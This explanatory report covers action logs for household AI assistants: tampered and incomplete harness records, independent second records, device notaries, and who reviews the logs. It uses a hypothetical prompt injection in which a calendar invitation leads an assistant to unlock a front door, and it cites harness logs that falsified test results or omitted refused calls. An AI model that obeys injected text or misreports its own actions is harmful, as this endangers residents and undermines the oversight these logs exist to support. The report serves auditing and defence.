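The records were useful for finding out what had gone wrong, since models that saw only the finished code identified the fault in at most 17% of runs. But readers were poor at telling whether a record was true. Gemini detected the most alterations, largely because it flagged so many records as suspect, including 42% of the unaltered ones.

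Even with Claude's 5% false-positive rate, most accusations would be false if tampering were rare. Suppose someone has altered 10 out of 1,000 household logs. Claude would flag about 5 of those 10, but also about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly nine out of ten accusations would be false.

Omissions were even harder to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words. A household that asked a model whether its log was faithful could therefore get a confident answer based on little evidence.

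### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues had more success with a second writer, a program outside the harness that recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every process started and file changed on the computer. One check looked for material in this outside record that the harness had left out of its own. The other looked for material found only in the harness's record, which would mean that the harness had added or changed it.

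The two checks found all 28 false records that had passed the hash check. In the strictest test, where the researchers fixed their rules before any of the runs, the checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text flagged none of 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84, but these had real gaps from SWE-agent's refused calls.

The rules need to be written carefully. In an earlier set of runs, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless condition, which is that the last output of a run never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the checks flagged only one clean record.

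A second writer also has to monitor the right source of information. In another test, a harness falsely reported to both the model and its own log that a failed software test had passed. The record of the model's conversation therefore contained the false result too, but the record of the computer's processes exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a home hub might report to both the assistant and the log that a door is locked while the bolt is open. Only data from the lock itself or another sensor could contradict that report.

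The outside record needed to be about 1.08 times as large as the records it checked, so a household should expect to store roughly twice as much. It is less certain whether the results apply to a household, because the tests were short coding tasks on a computer where a program could observe every process. A household assistant runs for months in a home where people also open doors by hand.

### Who could be the second writer in a home

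No published study appears to have tried this with a household assistant, so the table below is inferred from the coding tests and from how home networks work.

| Second writer | What it could confirm about 02:14 | What it would miss | Added privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock's own memory | The bolt moved, and perhaps whether the command came by keypad or network | Everything before the command | Small, a second list of door openings |
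| A hub from another maker | The command came from the assistant's account, and what other devices did | What the model had read | Moderate, a second history of the whole house |
| The router | The speaker, hub or lock exchanged data with the internet | The content, which is normally encrypted | Large, unless it ignores phones and laptops |
| The model provider's copy | The model received the calendar text and tried to unlock the door | Whether the door really opened | Largest, conversations and calendars held by another company |

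The lock's memory is the easiest and most direct check on the unlocking itself. The history has to stay in the lock, though, because if the lock only sends it to the assistant for storage, the assistant's maker controls both records. The router is the weakest of the four checks. It may have no record of the lock if the lock talks to the hub over a separate radio link, or of the calendar being read if the assistant did that entirely in the cloud.

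Only the model provider's copy could show the invitation and the refused first attempt. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside record exactly. But the provider is a second writer only if a different company runs the harness. This is possible with Home Assistant and an outside model, but Google supplies both the model and the harness for Gemini for Home. If the provider already receives the text to answer each request, the added privacy risk comes from keeping it. Like any transcript, this copy wouldn't show whether the words came from a resident or a film.

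A mismatch between two records doesn't always show who caused it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent keeps a signed log with a valid hash chain. The log lists three external emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. Similarly, if a lock recorded four openings and the assistant's log listed only three, the fourth could have come from the assistant or from someone using the keypad or the lock maker's app. The harness could settle this by sending a number with each command, and the lock would store that number with the time.

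Zhao also shows why a second record matters more for showing that an assistant followed a rule than for showing that it broke one. Suppose the maker claims that the assistant never unlocked the door in March without a resident's confirmation. A single unlocking by the assistant disproves this if a complete and independent record of confirmations has none for it. But to support the claim, someone has to rule out an extra unlocking that the harness never logged. The maker's log would look the same whether or not that unlocking happened, so checking the log can't settle the question. Zhao suggests that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and storage time. For a door, the time, the route and the command number might be enough.

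### Letting devices vouch for one another

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes an outside record for smart devices, including locks, that needs fewer resources. The device keeps its own log and sends only the hash and time of each entry to a trusted "notary", which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. Every hour, the notary combines the hashes into a single value and publishes it. If someone later changes the device's log, it no longer matches the published value, and extra data kept by the notary dates the changed entry to within a second.

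Another device involved in the event can ask the notary for a receipt. The assistant's hub, for example, could use a receipt for the lock's 02:14 entry to prove that the lock had logged the opening, even if someone later wiped the lock. Each device also keeps a running hash and overwrites the previous one. Someone who took over the lock at 02:20 therefore couldn't secretly rewrite a 02:14 entry that was still waiting to be sent.

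The notary needs about 8 kilobytes of storage per device per hour, or 69 megabytes a year, and a single large server handled roughly 700,000 entries a second. The design is meant for busy devices. If a whole home produces only 600 entries a day, a notary could store every 32-byte hash in about 7 megabytes a year.

Koisser and Sadeghi point out that the notary receives no information about an entry except its time. But for a front-door lock, the time is the sensitive part. The design also gives little protection against a dishonest maker if that maker is the notary. And like any hash chain, it can't reveal an event the device never logged or an entry that was false when it was logged.

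### When one log is enough

Arguably, a household doesn't need any of this for ordinary faults. If the assistant mistakes a film for a command or turns on the wrong lamp, its maker has little reason to falsify the log and good reason to keep it accurate, because its engineers use it to fix the product. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for an organisation's internal audits. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with their outside record, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A second writer would also give a thief or a jealous partner another record to look for.

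The argument for trusting the maker's record is weaker when the maker has something to lose. If the calendar invitation caused the assistant to open the door and a burglar came in, the log would be evidence about whether the maker should pay. The gaps in SWE-agent's logs also show that a log can omit the decisive step without anyone intending to hide it.

Testers could find out how often this happens in products on sale. They could have an assistant try to unlock a test door 1,000 times in different ways, including some refused attempts, and compare the maker's log with the lock's memory and their own record of the requests. If the log contained no errors or omissions, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3% for those kinds of events. Zhao proposes a similar test for auditors, in which researchers plant known violations, remove some of the records, re-sign the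 shortened log, and count how often the auditors reach the right verdict or correctly say that they can't tell. Insurers and consumer agencies could also count how many disputes depend on the maker's own conduct.

Whether a second record is justified may depend on who or what keeps it. Some locks already keep their own access log, so even a low error rate in the assistant makers' logs would justify checking the lock's log after an unexplained opening. The error rate would have to be much higher to justify storing a household's conversations and calendars with a second company.

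## Who reads the logs

A second record of the front door helps only if somebody compares it with the first. Residents, the maker's staff, investigators and public authorities can each access some of a household's log entries, and people have begun using language models to read logs. These readers' reasons for checking the logs vary widely, and so does the strength of the evidence that they check them.

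### Residents

The account holder usually needs only the app to read the log. *Activity log*, a help page from the smart lock maker Nuki, describes a list that gives the action, device, user and time. The owner can switch the list off in the menu where it appears.

Surveys of log reading have covered voice histories, not records of what devices did. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 US owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). A browser extension fetched recordings from each person's account so that people answered with real requests in mind. Le, Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 users for *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification* (2024). YouGov's *Even fewer are aware of how they personally can interact* reports only on awareness.

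| Survey | Knew they could see their recordings | Had looked at them |
|---|---|---|
| Malkin and colleagues | 44% | About 32%, including 3% who looked regularly |
| YouGov | About 41% | Not reported |
| Le and colleagues | Not comparable | About 18% |

Malkin and Le both recruited their survey participants from online panels, and 86% of Le's participants rated their computer skills as advanced or expert, so the general public may well read logs less. Among participants who believed that their assistant kept recordings but had never reviewed them, 60% thought reviewing them was unnecessary and 25% didn't know they could. Most of those who did review their recordings did so once a month. If a log keeps entries for seven days, one of the minimums in ETSI's draft, someone who checks it monthly would see less than a quarter of the entries.

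People in Malkin's survey mostly looked at the history out of curiosity, or because the speaker had given a strange answer and they wanted to know what it had heard. One used it to find the name of a song. In *Users' Activity Logs*, Alashwali (2026) found similar uses in 2021 interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia, some of whom used their history to find websites again. So a resident might check the log after music starts unexpectedly, but would have no reason to check it if a door unlocked at 02:14 and nobody noticed.

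People who notice something odd don't always check the log either. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) asked 16 smart-speaker users in Saudi Arabia what they would do if the speaker woke by itself and seemed to record a private conversation. Many would turn it off, mute it or disconnect it. One would check the settings and delete the history, which would destroy the evidence of what happened. Roughly half said they checked logs or adjusted settings, but the paper doesn't report the two separately.

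People who do check their logs may not find the right entry. Le and colleagues also interviewed ten Alexa users, seven of whom reported having between 370 and 15,836 records. Between 6% and 25% of each person's records were unintended. One participant said the sensitive ones "might be really buried". In *Erasing the Echo*, Cheng and Ramokapane (2025) watched 20 users try to delete their data, and many struggled to find and use the controls.

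Le and colleagues built a browser extension that checks Alexa's history every second, so residents don't have to check it themselves. It shows a pop-up notification or changes a smart light when Alexa has marked a recording as unintended or unintelligible. Interviewees found the light harder to miss and the notification easier to check later. A similar alert could notify someone that the door had opened. But the extension relies on Amazon's labels, so it would miss the calendar case, in which the resident did ask about tomorrow's appointments.

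Residents also see each other's records. In Malkin's survey, 57% of the people who had reviewed their history had come across someone else's recordings, but only four people had ever discussed one with the person in it. Nearly three quarters of all participants believed that nobody else at home could access their recordings, and some were probably wrong. The survey covered only people who controlled the device, so it can't show what other residents knew, and people who use logs to monitor their partners are unlikely to say so in a questionnaire.

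EU residents can legally request more data than the app displays. Article 4 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets users of a connected product obtain the data generated by its use, if the company holding the data can readily provide it. The company must supply the data free of charge, in a machine-readable format, with the information needed to interpret it. Article 1 extends this to virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product. Article 3 requires products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 to be designed so that users can access the data easily and, where relevant and technically feasible, directly.

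A resident could therefore ask for the lock's commands and reported states. It is less clear whether the right covers the text given to the model, and it generally excludes data that a company has inferred. The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it or receives the related service, so a lodger may have no claim to the lock's data. There appear to be no figures on how many households have made such a request.

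Access requests can also send a log to the wrong person. *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) cites a 2018 Washington Post report about an Alexa user who received 1,700 recordings of a stranger, which Amazon blamed on human error.

### The maker's staff

Company staff can often see more than the customer, and a complaint gives them a reason to look. In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had sent a recording of their conversation to one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who telephoned to warn them. The wife, Danielle, contacted Amazon repeatedly. An engineer told her that his colleagues had gone through her logs and "saw exactly what you said happened", according to a KIRO 7 report kept in the AI Incident Database. He apologised and said the device had guessed what they were saying, but gave no specific reason for what happened.

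Amazon gave the press a fuller account, quoted in Digital Trends' *Amazon explains fluke that saw Alexa send a private conversation*, which describes four misunderstandings in a row. The Echo woke because a word sounded like "Alexa", then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message. Alexa asked "To whom?" and mistook background talk for a name in the contact list. It asked whether the name was right, mistook more background talk for "right", and sent the message.

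The logs confirmed the customer's complaint, even though this embarrassed Amazon. They were less useful for settling whether the device gave audible notice, as Amazon says Alexa asked its two questions aloud and Danielle says she got no such notice. Both could be telling the truth if the volume was low or the couple were in another room. A log entry can show that the software played a question, but not that anyone heard it. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published the entries, so the public has only the company's interpretation of them. The review began only because the recipient happened to call.

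Other staff review recordings to improve speech recognition. In 2019, Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS revealed that people were rating voice clips for Amazon, Apple and Google. According to Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy*, leaked Google clips contained addresses and other details that let VRT NWS contact the people recorded. Malkin and colleagues ran their survey shortly before the news broke. Participants rated 31% of the recordings they heard as unacceptable for a company employee to check, compared with 15% for a computer program.

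This kind of reading would do little to help a household find out why its door was open. The reader checks whether Alexa correctly transcribed "unlock the front door", not whether the door should have opened. The clips are also a sample chosen for training, which probably wouldn't include the one from 02:14.

All three companies changed their practices after the disclosures. Apple suspended its programme in August 2019 and later asked customers to opt in. In January 2025 it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended Siri recordings and their disclosure to others. Amazon lets customers opt out of having their recordings reviewed, according to The Ambient's *How Big Tech use smart speaker recordings*.

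Cameras raised the same problem. Proton, a privacy company, recounts that in 2023 the FTC accused Ring of giving employees and contractors broad access to customers' videos, and alleged that some had watched recordings from sensitive places. One remedy would be to show customers, in their own history, each time a staff member opened it and why. A household could then tell an engineer investigating its complaint from one who was browsing.

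### Investigators and courts

Police generally need a legal order or the resident's consent to get records from the maker. The best-known early case began in Arkansas in 2015, when a man was found dead in a hot tub and police wanted audio from the homeowner's Echo. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced by Zeus News, Amazon at first resisted the demand and then gave in. It handed over the recordings in 2017 after the defendant agreed. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge later that year, so no jury had to decide how far to trust the recordings.

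The makers of some products cannot give investigators readable logs. Apple, for example, cannot read the activity history in its Home app, so investigators would have to get the entries from a resident's device within 30 days, which makes preservation urgent. Babun and colleagues describe five steps in digital forensics: identifying, preserving, recovering, analysing and presenting evidence. In their example, a fire breaks out in an office at night, and investigators want to know whether a door opened beforehand and whether anyone was in the room. If the system has already overwritten the entries that would show this, investigators cannot recover, analyse or present them.

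In civil cases, the defendant often holds the log. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this problem. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Older products generally stay under the previous rules.

Suppose an assistant switches off the heating in January while the family is away, and a pipe freezes and floods the kitchen. Under Article 9, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present that evidence in an easily understood form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must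 presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, although the maker can try to rebut that.

This gives a maker a strong reason to produce a log it has, but the Directive doesn't require it to keep one. A disclosure order can't recover an entry the maker deleted after a week under its ordinary retention rules. The family should export its own history at once and ask the maker in writing to preserve the rest. The front door is a harder case than the pipe, because the Directive covers damage to property and a court might not treat a stolen laptop as damaged.

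The Wisconsin interviews about abuse cases suggest that courts have little experience with smart-home records, and the Directive has not yet applied to any product.

### Authorities and independent testers

A market surveillance authority is a public body that checks whether products on sale obey the law. Article 14 of the EU's Regulation 2019/1020 requires member states to let these authorities demand technical documents and data from companies, including access to embedded software where they need it to judge compliance. They can also buy products under a false name and take them apart. A complaint, an accident or a planned inspection could prompt them to act.

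These powers are better suited to testing products in a laboratory than to investigating what happened in a home. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's monitoring duty begins in December 2027, an authority could buy an assistant, connect it to a test lock, have it open the lock and check whether the log meets that duty. The authority would learn whether the product can keep a proper record, and it wouldn't have to read about anyone's private life. But it wouldn't learn why a particular family's door opened.

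No authority appears to have published an examination of a household assistant's action logs. Independent testers have come closer, but have concentrated on privacy settings. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) audited Google Home, Alexa and Siri and had participants look for controls such as the one that disables voice history. On Alexa, that setting could take up to 36 hours to take effect. The same approach would work for action logs, by giving people an unexplained event and timing how long they take to find its cause.

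### AI reviewers

A language model could read the thousands of log entries that residents find too boring to read. There is little published evidence on this, and much of it comes from software testing.

*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a Google tool that starts when a test of several software components fails. It merges the logs from different machines into one stream sorted by time and passes them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then turns the log lines in the model's answer into links so that a developer can check them. A home version could merge the records of the lock, the hub and the assistant the same way, provided their clocks agree.

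A more capable reader still can't find information that a log doesn't contain. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) notes that logs can show what happened, but explaining why may take monitoring data, a map of how the parts connect and expert knowledge. According to *DiLLS* (2026), even experts have trouble deciding where to look first in the long logs that AI agents produce. A failed action may also matter little because a later one made up for it, so a model that flagged every refused command in a home would raise many false alarms.

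Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) ran the closest test in a home setting, in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. They connected models to Home Assistant and used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 failure scenarios, including power cuts, half-finished automations and sensors that disagree. After checking the scenarios by hand, they used 25 for testing and compared each model's commands with the correct ones.

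Their score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's commands that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct commands that it gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a power cut calls for four commands and a model gives five, two of them correct. Then *P* is 40%, *R* is 50% and F1 is 44%. The six models scored between 33% and 49%, depending on the model and its setup. On ordinary requests involving several devices, the best reached 90%.

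With only 25 cases, the margins of error were mostly 8 to 10 points either way, so the differences between the better models mean little. The researchers also chose models partly for their low cost, and stronger ones exist. More importantly, the score is based on the commands a model gives to deal with a failure, not on whether it diagnoses the cause correctly from a log. A model could find the cause and choose a poor remedy, or restore the lights without knowing why they went out. The result is a reason not to let such an agent repair a home unsupervised, but it is weak evidence of how well one would explain the door.

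An AI reviewer should be unable to operate the devices. In the calendar case, the log contains the invitation with the words "unlock the front door", and a reviewing model could mistake them for an instruction, as the assistant did. A reviewer that diagnoses by experiment might also open the lock to test a theory about it, which would be worse than having no reviewer. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) lets models run tests on a simulated espresso machine and warns that using its methods on real appliances may damage them.

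An AI reviewer's conclusions need checking too, since the models that Dai and colleagues tested often missed altered records. A useful reviewer would pick out a few events, show the log entries behind each, and leave a person to decide what the events mean.

### Who should do the reviewing

Residents have the strongest claim to read the log, because it is about them and only they know some of what it leaves out, such as whether someone came home late or a film was on. Their review also exposes the fewest private details to outsiders. But the surveys suggest that most residents won't look unless something prompts them, and the person most likely to look is the account holder, who may be the one misusing the system. The morning question about unexpected events, suggested earlier, would help prompt residents to look. Sending it to every adult would reduce the reliance on the account holder,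 but all of them would then learn who was up at night.

The maker has engineers who understand the entries, and it can see patterns across thousands of homes. If calendar invitations opened 40 doors in one week, no single family could discover the pattern, but the maker could find it and correct the fault for everyone. The Portland case shows that a review by the maker can work, though the customer first got a confirmation and an apology, while the detailed explanation went to the press. A maker facing a large claim also has a reason to interpret its logs in its own favor, and the contractor disclosures make it hard to argue that staff should read logs routinely without being asked.

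An outside body could read logs only after serious events, such as an injury, a burglary or a fire, much as accident investigators do for aircraft. It would have no product to defend and, unlike routine industry reviews, would leave nearly all logs unread. But this approach depends on somebody reporting the event while the log still exists. It would also overlook near misses, such as a door that opened at night and closed again with nothing stolen, which might reveal the fault before anyone is hurt.

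The three proposals rest on different guesses about behaviour: that residents will answer a question, that makers will report their own faults candidly, and that serious events will come to light in time. A field study could test all of them. Researchers could recruit 400 households and assign them at random to four groups of 100:

- residents with the ordinary history and no prompts
- residents who get a question after an unusual event
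- households whose flagged events go to the maker's staff
- households whose logs stay sealed until a resident reports a problem to an outside panel

Once during the six-month study, the assistant in each home would open a test lock on an empty box, from a cause the researchers had planted. Some causes would be faults in the assistant itself, so that the maker's staff would sometimes have a fault to admit. The families would know this might happen, but not when. The researchers would count how often somebody noticed within a week and named the right cause, how many private entries people read in the process, and how many residents felt watched by others at home. Every adult would have to consent separately and be able to leave without giving the others a reason.

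With 100 homes in each group, the study could probably distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 50%, but not from one of 35%. If prompted residents did about as well as the maker's staff, there would be little reason to let staff read flagged events by default. If the panel heard about few of the openings, it couldn't be the only reviewer. Volunteers who expect a planted event will probably watch more closely than other people, so the researchers should also record how often each group opens its log in the months after the event, once families know it is over.
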